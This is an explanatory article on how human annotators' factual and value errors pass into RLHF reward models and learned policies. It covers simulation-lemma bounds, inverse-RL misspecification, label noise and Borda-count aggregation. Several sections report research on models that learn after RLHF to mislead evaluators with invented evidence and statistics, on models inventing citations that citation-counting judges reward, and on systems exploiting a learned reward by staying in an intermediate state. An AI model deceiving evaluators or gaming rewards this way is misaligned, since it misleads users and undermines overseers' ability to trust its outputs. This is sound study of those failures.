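To detect a mistake that annotators share, researchers need an answer key. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses two tasks that have one. In the first, 35 evaluators with experience of reading and question answering saw a long text, a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

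The evaluators judged the output of small language models before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements about similar arguments and the other on general preferences from a chatbot comparison website. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, as a simple substitute for human judgement.

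| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs they approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval of the models' output rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the output's accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance.

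When most people approve a wrong answer, adding more evaluators makes the labels worse. Suppose each evaluator independently has a 41.0% chance of approving a wrong answer. A majority of three would approve it 37% of the time. If the chance is 65.1%, the majority would approve it 72% of the time. These figures only illustrate the effect, since real answers differ in how convincing they are. A developer who looked only at agreement could mistake the second group for the better one.

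Before RLHF, the models often invented irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. After RLHF, their invented evidence was more convincing and their arguments were consistent. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The faulty programs also became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests that a student wrote.

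Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of ordinary RLHF, but *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later ICLR Blogposts article, casts doubt on that. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models in the reading task were never given the text that the question was about, so the models could reward a convincing argument but not check whether it was right. The model in training was given only the beginning of the text, which wasn't enough to work out the answer in 86% to 88% of the examples. When the three researchers repeated the training, the model learned to pick the same letter nearly every time, whatever the question. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

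The reviewers then repeated one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward, using a newer model and the full texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. When they kept the newer model but cut the texts again, accuracy stayed near chance. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate, since people in a hurry can't check a long text either. That is reasonable to study, but they didn't mention the missing text in their paper and described the set-up as standard practice.

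The study is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It is still good evidence about the evaluators, because capable people who tried to judge correctly made more mistakes on the second set of answers, whatever made those answers more convincing. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they expect the problem to be real for some systems.

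*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern from a different experiment. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. In a set of questions about politics, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading someone with true statements) each became about 4% more frequent. Vague, evasive wording increased by nearly 10%. These figures describe the answers, not how many people believed them, so they support the worry about misleading language but don't show that annotators made more errors.

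### Citations that nobody checks

A citation makes a claim easy to check, but people may trust the claim just because it has a citation. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied about 12,000 votes from visitors to a public website. Each visitor asked their own question, saw answers from two unnamed AI models, and voted for the better answer. Most of the models could search the web. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim it was attached to.

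In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison for questions about scientific research. Their first voters were 102 researchers who had each published at least two papers and received an hour's training. The site later opened to others and collected more than 20,000 votes in total.

Both teams estimated how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with winning. A weight of 0 means no association, while a weight of 0.29 means that a one-unit advantage on the standardised scale raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 57%.

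| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| More citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| More irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, counted together with contradicting ones |
| More citations that contradict the claim | No significant effect | Counted with irrelevant ones |
| Greater length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

In Search Arena, irrelevant citations raised an answer's chances of being preferred about as much as supporting ones. Some of the cited pages were only loosely related to the claim, and others contained a subtly different claim. The researchers judging answers in SciArena preferred those whose citations supported the claims to those whose citations didn't.

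Three experts reviewed 100 of the Search Arena votes and, leaving out ties, agreed with the visitor 68% of the time, so visitors weren't voting at random. It also isn't certain that irrelevant citations persuaded anyone, since Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis finds correlations, not causes. An answer with many citations may also be more thorough, and a visitor may want pages to read next even if they don't support the answer's claims.

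Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analyzed 12,249 of the SciArena votes and 169 comparisons by people with PhDs from another dataset, ResearchQA. They estimated the effect of each feature while holding several others constant, including answer length. The experts preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources but had fewer citations overall. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points in SciArena and 6.5 in ResearchQA. Zhao and colleagues had found a slight preference for more citations. The two results are compatible if people like additional sources but dislike repeated citations of the same ones, since a simple count includes both.

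In ResearchQA, experts also penalised answers whose numbered citations didn't match the list of references. A typical increase in mismatches set an answer back about 10 percentage points. The penalty is sensible, but it doesn't show that the experts checked any facts, since a reader can spot a missing reference without opening the sources. Hou and colleagues warn that experts take shortcuts too.

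A judge that only counts citations would reward invented ones. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) built an automatic judge that looked at the surface features of citations without checking whether the sources existed. It preferred the output of models given further training, such as RLHF, to that of the original models 86% of the time, mainly because the further-trained models cited more. When asked for sources, those models also invented them much more often. Naboulsi concludes that rewards of this kind are "possibly, but not proven" to be the cause of the invented sources, because the models may just be following the instruction to cite something.

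### Expertise, time and incentives

Expertise is the obvious explanation for the difference between Search Arena and SciArena, but the studies also differed in other ways. A researcher who knows the field may recognise a cited paper and remember that it is about something else, while someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer would find it hard to notice. But SciArena also trained its first voters, removed formatting that might sway them, and gave both models the same passages from the literature. Its subject also makes people think about sources. The two teams used different language models to label citations, and either model could have mislabelled some. Nobody has randomly assigned the same pairs of answers to experts and non-experts, which would separate the effect of expertise from the effects of these other differences.

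Expertise is also narrow. When three of SciArena's creators reviewed 150 votes from the wider research community, they didn't know enough about the subject to judge 17 of them. They considered 12 of the other 133 wrong. Wang and colleagues removed requests that contained code because their annotators weren't programmers.

Expertise does not guarantee agreement either. The psychiatrists agreed far less than the experts in SciArena, where a second expert from a similar field made the same choice 82% of the time (kappa 0.76), and experts who judged a pair again after at least two weeks repeated their choice 94% of the time. The measures are not directly comparable, but the tasks may explain the gap. An expert can check an answer about published research against the papers it cites, while the psychiatrists had to guess how an unknown person in distress would react to a message, with no source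 to consult.

The time limit probably explains much of the error in the reading task. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, so reading one in three minutes would require a speed of more than 1,200 words a minute, several times faster than most people can read. The answer key came from people with no time limit. The evaluators used all three minutes both before and after RLHF, and had to rely heavily on the argument they were shown. In the programming task, the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, up from 540) but still made more mistakes, so less effort doesn't explain the change.

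Paying evaluators for accuracy didn't prevent the errors either. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct judgement in the reading task and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, the payments may have led students to claim more certainty than they had. Students who claimed to be certain earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong, while those who admitted to being unsure earned $2. A student with no idea could therefore expect $5 from claiming certainty, the average of $9 and $1. The researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they acknowledge that the stated confidence is not a true probability. Under a proper scoring rule, students who couldn't tell would have had no financial reason to claim certainty.

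## How does a person's factual mistake reach the learned policy?

A person's factual mistake can enter a system's model of the dynamics or its reward function. The system can correct a mistake in the dynamics model by observing the world. But if the mistake has been recorded in the reward function as a preference, better information about the world won't remove it, and the policy may keep pursuing a goal that nobody has.

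### Planning with wrong probabilities

Suppose a patient has recovered from an illness that never comes back. Each healthy year is worth 1, and each ill year is worth 0. The experts who supplied the system's dynamics mistakenly put the chance of a relapse at 0.5% a year, and thought that anyone who relapsed would stay ill. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the patient's future is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100. The system also multiplies by the 99.5% chance of staying well for each year that passes, so it calculates 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.995), or 66.9.

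Now suppose a drug taken for life prevents relapses, but its side effects reduce the value of each healthy year to 0.7. A future on the drug is worth 70. The system prescribes it because 70 is more than 66.9, so an error of half a percentage point reduces the value of the patient's future from 100 to 70.

The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how much effect such errors can have. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) states it for rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in any reward and ε_T the largest error in the dynamics, measured by adding up the absolute differences between the true and assumed probabilities of each possible next state. In the relapse example, the chance of staying well is 0.005 too low and the chance of relapse is 0.005 too high, so ε_T is 0.01.

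To derive the lemma, take one policy and compare its expected future reward in the real world with its expected future reward in the system's model. Let *D* be the largest difference for any starting state. It has three sources:

- The reward for the current step can be wrong by ε_R.
- The model can put ε_T/2 of the probability on the wrong next state. At worst, this swaps the best possible future, worth 1/(1 − γ), for one worth nothing, and the loss is γε_T/(2(1 − γ)).
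- The same errors can happen again from the next state onward, which adds at most γ*D*.

Adding these gives

*D* ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)) + γ*D*,

and solving for *D* gives the lemma:

*D* ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

If γ is 0.99 and both errors are 0.01, the reward term is 1 and the dynamics term is 49.5, while the maximum return for any policy is 100. A wrong reward adds 0.01 to the error at each step, but a wrong probability can put the system in the wrong state and so affect every later step, which is why the dynamics term contains 1/(1 − γ)².

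These are worst cases, and the lemma exaggerates even the worst case. It allows the model to misplace another 0.5% of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. With γ at 0.999, the dynamics term is 4,995, although no policy could earn more than 1,000. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the model and the real world still have in common, which shrinks by a factor of at worst 1 − ε_T/2 per step. This gives them the exact limit:

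1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.01 can change the result by at most 33.1 if it is in the dynamics alone, or 1 if it is in the reward alone. The relapse example reaches the limit for dynamics exactly, since 100 − 66.9 is 33.1. That limit is much lower when the horizon is shorter. If γ is 0.9, the most a policy can earn is 10, and the same error in the dynamics changes the result by at most 0.43.

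These limits apply to the error in evaluating a single policy. A system that uses the wrong model to choose a policy can lose up to twice as much, because it may overrate the policy it chooses and underrate the best one.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from the lemma that errors in the reward are not severe compared with errors in the dynamics. That holds for errors of the same numerical size, but people's errors about facts and values may differ in size. A reward that is wrong by 0.5 at every step can lower the return by 50 when γ is 0.99, while many errors in the dynamics don't lower it at all, for example when the model confuses two equally good states. The lemma therefore doesn't show that people's factual mistakes do more damage in practice than their unreliable answers about values.

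The same survey describes a second version of the lemma, which uses the average error in the situations that the training data cover and adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that produced the data. That departure matters when people supply the beliefs, because they are probably most accurate about situations they have often been in. A system that searches for the best plan may find one that nobody has tried, where people's beliefs are least reliable.

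### Assuming that people know the facts

A system with a perfect model of the dynamics can still learn the wrong reward if it assumes that people have the same information it does. The sceptical patient values a cure at 10 but halves every probability the doctor gives, so the system infers that the patient values a cure at 5, and the factual mistake becomes an error in the learned reward.

Here a large false belief produced a large error in the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that the standard methods can't guarantee a small error even when the false belief is small. They measure the distance between two rewards from 0, when the rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. Most pairs of rewards are close to 0.5. If the person's beliefs about the dynamics differ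 at all from the learner's assumptions, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. The theorem covers optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy behaviour.

The proof redistributes reward between an action's possible outcomes. Suppose a drug works 51% of the time, but patients believe it works 50% of the time. The side effects reduce the reward by 3, as before. The table compares an ordinary patient with a very unusual one.

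| | Ordinary patient | Strange patient |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the drug works | 10 | −490 |
| Value if it fails | 0 | 500 |
| Average if it works 50% of the time, minus side effects | 2 | 2 |
| Average if it works 51% of the time, minus side effects | 2.1 | −7.9 |

Both patients think taking the drug is worth 2, so they behave the same way. At the true probability, the ordinary patient should take it and the strange patient should refuse. A learner that sees only their behaviour must infer the same reward for both, so it will be badly wrong about one of them. Even if the belief were wrong by only a hundredth of a percentage point, larger numbers in the table would have the same effect.

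Skalse and Abate also give an example on a grid whose edges wrap around. Someone thinks the floor is slippery, so that pressing "right" moves a robot right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. In fact, the robot always moves in the direction pressed. One possible reward gives 1 for each of these three moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Under both, moves to the left have the same rewards with the signs reversed, and moves straight up or down get 0. The person will therefore press "right" under either reward, although on the real floor the robot should go right under the first and left under the second.

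Even a slightly false belief therefore means that a learner with the right model of Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy behaviour is no longer guaranteed to rank every policy correctly in the same environment. Skalse and Abate also prove that the learner isn't even guaranteed to find the best policy. Being wrong about β, which sets how often people make random slips, is much less serious. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that this error only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

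The theorem is about what could happen, so one strange patient is enough to rule out a guarantee. If the learner assumes that a failed treatment is worth 0 apart from its side effects, it can exclude the strange patient. It then infers that the ordinary patient values a cure at 5/0.51, or about 9.8, instead of 10.

### Conditions that limit the damage

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also begin with a bad worst case. They consider actions on a continuous scale, such as how hard to press a pedal. They show that, for any set of recorded actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner expects, but whose reward is so different from the one the learner infers that the squared error is more than half the largest possible.

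Hong and colleagues construct this person by changing the behaviour only in tiny ranges around the actions that happen to be in the data. Real people are unlikely to differ from a model in just those places, so the researchers look for conditions that exclude such cases.

Their main condition is *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, as the reward for one option rises, an option that has become less attractive can't become more attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this condition, and if the data would single out one reward for a learner with the correct model of the person, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most

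(2/*c*) × average divergence.

The *divergence* measures how badly the learner's model predicts the person's choices and is 0 when it predicts them perfectly. A better model of the person therefore lowers the limit on the error. The number *c* is larger when a change in the reward has a clearer effect on behaviour.

For false beliefs about the dynamics, the divergence is at most

2*kR*Δ/(1 − γ)²,

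where *k* is the number of actions, *R* is the largest reward and Δ is the error in the person's beliefs, measured in the same way as ε_T. The familiar 1/(1 − γ)² makes this limit very loose over long horizons. With two actions, rewards of up to 1, γ at 0.99 and an error of 0.01, it is 400. By comparison, the divergence is only 0.69 if someone always picks one of two options and the model expects a coin toss. The formula shows that the error must shrink as beliefs improve, but it doesn't show that the error is small.

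The experiments are more reassuring, because small differences between the learner's model of a person and the person's behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. In three small grids, simulated people chose between a nearby square worth 1 and a more distant goal worth more, with lava along the way. They underestimated the 30% chance that a move would go in the wrong direction. The learner assumed they knew this chance and inferred the goal's value from their behaviour.

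Hong and colleagues also collected flights from ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, the spacecraft game that Reddy and colleagues used. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them. They then tested how well learners could infer where the players were trying to land, using models of the players that ranged from nearly perfect play to this imitation. The learners' error fell as their models became more like the real players.

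In each of these experiments, the learner had to find only one number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, so it could not arrive at a strange reward like the one that pays 500 when a drug fails. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume the data determine a single reward, which is usually false, and don't establish how often strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues themselves describe a simple navigation problem in which it fails. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the squared distance between rewards, because two rewards can be numerically close yet rank policies in opposite ways.

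The two sets of results are compatible because they allow different sets of possible rewards. If a learner only has to estimate a few numbers with a clear meaning, such as the value of a cure, the experiments are good evidence that a slightly false belief will do limited damage. They are much weaker evidence about a large neural network that can attach any reward to any outcome. A small error in the reward can also matter after the environment changes. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments would greatly magnify a small disagreement between the learned reward and the true one, so they can't guarantee a limit on the loss in an unknown environment.

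### Rewarding a step towards the goal

A system can also go wrong by treating a means to an end as something people want for its own sake. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, an assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Suppose she eats them for her health, but they have no health benefit. An assistant that has learned "Alice wants to be healthy" can stop serving them once it finds this out, but one that has learned "Alice wants vegetables" will keep serving them, because nothing it learns about health affects that reward.

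Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states to show how much damage this confusion can cause even if the person has all the facts right. The system spends most of its time in a common state. When it tries to leave, it has probability ε at each step of reaching an intermediate state. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which is worth *M* and leads back to the common state. In the table, ε = 0.01, *M* = 100, and the learned reward is assumed to be correct except in the intermediate state, where it is 5 instead of −1.

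| State | True reward per step | Learned reward per step | Average steps per round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 5 | 1 |
| Goal | 100 | 100 | 1 |

A round trip takes 102 steps on average. It earns a true reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step, and a learned reward of 105, or about 1.03 per step. Staying in the intermediate state earns a learned reward of 5 per step, so the system stays there. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible average.

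A smaller error than the one in the table would also make the system stay. Staying looks better than making the round trip whenever the learned reward for the intermediate state is above 100/101 (about 0.99), which is less than 1% of the reward for the goal. We can also describe the error as mixing the true reward with *V*, the expected future reward. In this example, 3% *V* is enough to make the system stay. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of *V*, however small, leads to the worst policy if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to return to. Potential shaping doesn't cause this problem because it subtracts the extra reward when the system leaves a state, instead of adding it again at every step.

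An environment is vulnerable to this problem when the system can rarely return to states with high reward but can often visit a state that makes future reward likely and is worth little in itself. Both conditions hold in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player has to fetch a key. In a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, a system trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder on the way to the key, where it kept receiving that reward. Reaching the goal would have ended the level.

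Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, then for longer periods, until the patient no longer needs treatment. An AI that had learned to reward the one-minute exercise could repeat it forever, since a cured patient would stop coming. This case is hypothetical, and the theorem about small errors applies only to the three-state example, so it is unclear how often real environments are this sensitive to them.

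If the person also has a false belief, *V* may be high for a state that is a dead end. A learner that confuses *V* with reward will then send the system there. Correcting the system's model of the dynamics doesn't help, because that model already predicts the dead end and the system goes there for the reward. Learning from bootstrapped returns, which estimates *V* separately from the reward, can avoid this if people make choices the way the method assumes.

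### When the system can correct the mistake

A person's false belief does no lasting harm if the system uses it to interpret their choices but uses the true dynamics to plan. The sceptical patient, who wrongly refuses drugs that work between 30% and 60% of the time, shows why the system must do both. The table gives the result of each combination of probabilities when the doctor's figures are correct.

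| Probabilities used to interpret the choices | Probabilities used to plan | Inferred value of a cure | Drugs the system accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's | Doctor's | 5 | Those that work more than 60% of the time |
| Doctor's | Patient's | 5 | None |
| Patient's | Patient's | 10 | Those that work more than 60% of the time |
| Patient's | Doctor's | 10 | Those that work more than 30% of the time |

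Only the last combination gives the patient what they want. In the second row, the system counts the patient's scepticism twice, first when it infers the value of a cure and again when it plans. It rejects even a drug that always works, because half of 5 is less than 3.

The system needs evidence from the world to plan correctly, and gathering it can take time. In the relapse example, a doctor who followed patients for 600 patient-years and saw no relapses would have good evidence that the true rate was below 0.5% a year, because at that rate the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. Until those records exist, the system may keep prescribing a drug that nobody needs.

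To interpret choices correctly, the system needs to know what the person believed. It can ask them, or infer their beliefs from tasks with a known goal, as Reddy and colleagues did. Their method also requires the real dynamics, either known in advance or learned from separate data. To rule out far-fetched explanations, they sometimes assumed that people could be wrong about which button did what, but would expect only results that some button could really produce. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) similarly infers an agent's beliefs from how it searches for food. In tests, the inferred beliefs closely matched the agent's actual ones. The method can also test for superstitions, such as a belief that two unrelated food sources tend to fill up together.

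Neither method makes every false belief harmless. A system that attributes the wrong false belief to someone can misinterpret them as badly as one that assumes they have no false beliefs.

### When a false belief reveals what someone wants

A person's factual mistake can make their choices more informative if the learner accounts for it. Suppose a drug works one time in ten and taking it has a downside of 3. One patient values a cure at 10 and another values it at 20. With correct beliefs, both refuse, because their expected benefits of 1 and 2 are less than 3. If both instead believe the drug works one time in five, the first still refuses, since 2 is less than 3, but the second accepts, since 4 is more than 3. A learner that accounts for this optimism can infer that the second patient values a cure at more than 15, while one that assumes the patient knows the true odds will wrongly infer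 a value of more than 30.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested this idea in *Human irrationality* using simulated people with various biases. Some overestimated the chance of good outcomes, some misjudged how random the world was, and others looked only a few steps ahead. The researchers created 20 random environments, each with ten states and 64 possible rewards, and calculated the probability an ideal learner would assign to the correct reward after watching a simulated person act.

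When the learner knew the person's exact bias, every type of bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses could make behaviour more informative about the reward than perfect rationality. A particular degree of optimism helped most. In a small grid with a dangerous hole, a rational person avoided the hole whichever of two rewards was larger, while an optimist headed for the larger one despite the risk. Extreme biases, however, often made the reward harder to infer.

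A driving simulation showed a similar effect for short-sightedness. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four possible rewards, so the learner could infer almost nothing about the reward from watching them. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Watching them removed about half of the learner's uncertainty about the reward.

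When the learner wrongly assumed that people were rational apart from random slips, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. A learner that knew the type of bias, but not its exact strength, often did much better. This is encouraging for preference learning, since a doctor may be able to tell that a patient is too hopeful without knowing exactly how much.

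These experiments used simulated people with one bias each, whereas real people have several at once. Chan and colleagues chose simulations partly because nobody can look up a real person's true reward to check the answer. They suggest that people could even learn to act irrationally when demonstrating a task, to reveal more about what they want. It would be simpler and safer to ask the optimistic patient how much they value a cure than to let them take a drug that will probably fail.

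## How do errors and conflicts about values reach the learned policy?

Random mistakes in people's answers usually weaken what a reward model learns without changing which answer it ranks first. Biases that many annotators share can reverse the ranking, and so can the way a method combines answers from people who want different things. Training a policy then makes these problems worse, because it favors high-scoring answers, including those the reward model overrates.

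Value questions have no answer key, so an "error" here means an answer the person would not give on most occasions or would withdraw on reflection. Two people who want different things may both be answering correctly.

### Random mistakes

Most reward models use the *Bradley–Terry model*, the same formula that converted the scores of two clips into the probability of choosing one of them. It predicts that people will choose answer A more often the further A's score is above answer B's. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If people chose A in 90% of the comparisons, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20.

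Now imagine that annotators click the wrong button on 20% of comparisons, whatever the content. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give the general rule. If a share *p* of people truly prefer A, and a share ε of labels end up reversed, the share of labels that favour A is

(1 − ε)*p* + ε(1 − *p*).

When *p* is 0.9 and ε is 0.2, the share of labels favoring A is 0.72 + 0.02, or 74%. A still scores higher, but the gap between the scores falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

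When 20% of the labels are wrong, no preference can look stronger than 80%, so strong preferences shrink the most. The reward gap for a 99% preference shrinks from 4.60 to 1.35, while the gap for a 74% preference shrinks from 1.05 to 0.59. This can change which answer scores higher when a reward model adds up an answer's merits. Three small merits of 1.05 add up to less than one large merit of 4.60, but with the wrong labels, the three small merits add up to 1.77 and the large one is only 1.35.

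More labels can make up for random flips. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, A's lead over an even split shrinks to 0.6 of its true size, so detecting a narrow lead takes about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many labels. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that unlimited comparisons still rank options by their average value when the noise in how people value them is independent and follows the same reasonable distribution for every option.

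Collecting more labels doesn't remove a bias that annotators share, just as it doesn't remove a shared error about facts. Suppose 90% of people would, on reflection, want honest criticism of their essay, but flattery is tempting enough to reverse 60% of their choices. The same formula gives 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1, so only 42% of the labels favour honesty, and the learner infers that most people want flattery. Xu and colleagues try to correct for flips by estimating a separate flip rate for each pair from features such as the length of the answers. They can't get that rate from the share of labels alone, because 42% of the labels would also favour honesty if nobody had made a mistake and 42% of people wanted it.

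### How much wrong labels cost in practice

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, reversed a set share of the labels and measured how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's. They used a large reward model instead of people to supply the correct labels and judge the results. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45% of the labels were wrong. The steep fall is consistent with the arithmetic, since an error rate of ε shrinks the preferred answer's lead in the labels to 1 − 2ε of its true size, and this fraction halves between error rates of 40% and 45%.

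More recent tests also show that reward models tolerate a lot of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that replacing half of the labels in HelpSteer2 with random ones lowered accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 84.3% to 75.7%. Some random labels are right by chance, so fewer than half of all the labels were wrong.

A reward model's accuracy can understate the damage from wrong labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped labels in HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons of chatbot answers. Flipping 10% of them lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of better and worse answers shrank much faster. It halved at a flip rate of 16% for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Much of this is the harmless shrinkage described above, since the formula predicts that a 90% preference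 will lose about 45% of its gap at a flip rate of 16%.

Wu's test of which answers the reward models select is more worrying. Each model chose the best of up to 64 answers to each request, and another reward model, trained on the original labels, scored the chosen answers. Selection helped less as the flip rate rose, and didn't help at all at 50%. But the model trained at 50%, where the labels are pure noise, still gave its chosen answers higher scores the more answers it had to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

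It also matters which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the closest scores, the gap nearly disappeared, but reversing the 30% with the most different scores left it largely intact. People also waver most on close pairs, as the kidney experiments showed. But someone who wavers reverses only some of their close choices, while Wu reversed all of them, so real wavering should do less harm.

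*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. If they were all random mistakes, the dataset would be close to the range of error rates where Gao, Alon and Metzler saw performance collapse. But a label that looks wrong may reflect an annotator's unusual tastes, and Zhang and colleagues attributed most disagreements in two other datasets to differences in taste.

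### People who want different things

Reward models are usually trained on everyone's comparisons without information about who made them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the pairs are chosen evenly and there are enough comparisons, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks the options by their *Borda count*. This measure, named after an old voting rule, is the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others.

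The Borda count can pick an option that loses a majority vote and has a much lower average value. For example, a clinic's chatbot might describe a drug in full detail, give a summary, or give a clumsily worded version of the summary. In the table, 60% of patients want the details and 40% want something short.

| Answer | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
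|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full details | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% and 60% | 60% |
| Summary | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 40% and 100% | 70% |
| Clumsy summary | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 40% and 0% | 20% |

Patients prefer full details to each alternative by 60 to 40, and full details have by far the highest average value. But the summary has the highest Borda count, because everyone prefers it to the clumsy version. The scores that best fit these comparisons put the summary 0.31 above full details, so the reward model predicts that 58% of patients would choose the summary over full details, when only 40% did.

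If the developer had left out the clumsy summary, full details would have won, so the result depends on which inferior answers are in the comparison. The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie, a known weakness that Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the patients who want details pretended to prefer the clumsy summary to the good one, the good summary's count would drop to 40% and full details would win.

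Even a simple majority can conflict with average welfare. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of its users are well off and lose 1 unit of welfare by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20. Mentioning the grant raises average welfare by 3.2, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out. If the poorer students gained only 2, mentioning it would lower the average by 0.4, so leaving it out would be better. The comparisons would be the same in both cases, because they record which answer each student prefers and not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues can therefore prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average welfare from anonymous comparisons, however many it gets.

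People's inconsistency supplies some of the missing information, since people with stronger preferences choose the same way more reliably. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how far this helps. Suppose that a person who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time, and that each person makes one comparison. No method can then guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average value. As people choose more reliably, the worst case for RLHF becomes at least about twice as bad as the best guarantee of any method. RLHF's worst case becomes far worse when developers limit how much training may change the model, as they usually do.

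*Nash learning from human feedback*, an alternative to RLHF, achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons, so it would choose full details in the clinic example. These results concern the worst possible populations, and Gölz and colleagues don't measure how much real users lose. Average value also may not be the right goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the few people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and choosing between a majority and an average is itself a value judgment.

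A developer's own instructions can create the same conflict. For HH-RLHF, some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on *jailbreaks*, which are requests worded to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range when the labels conflict. Penalising answers with a wide range reduced how often the model preferred the harmful answer from 32% to 13%, without changing how well it judged helpfulness.

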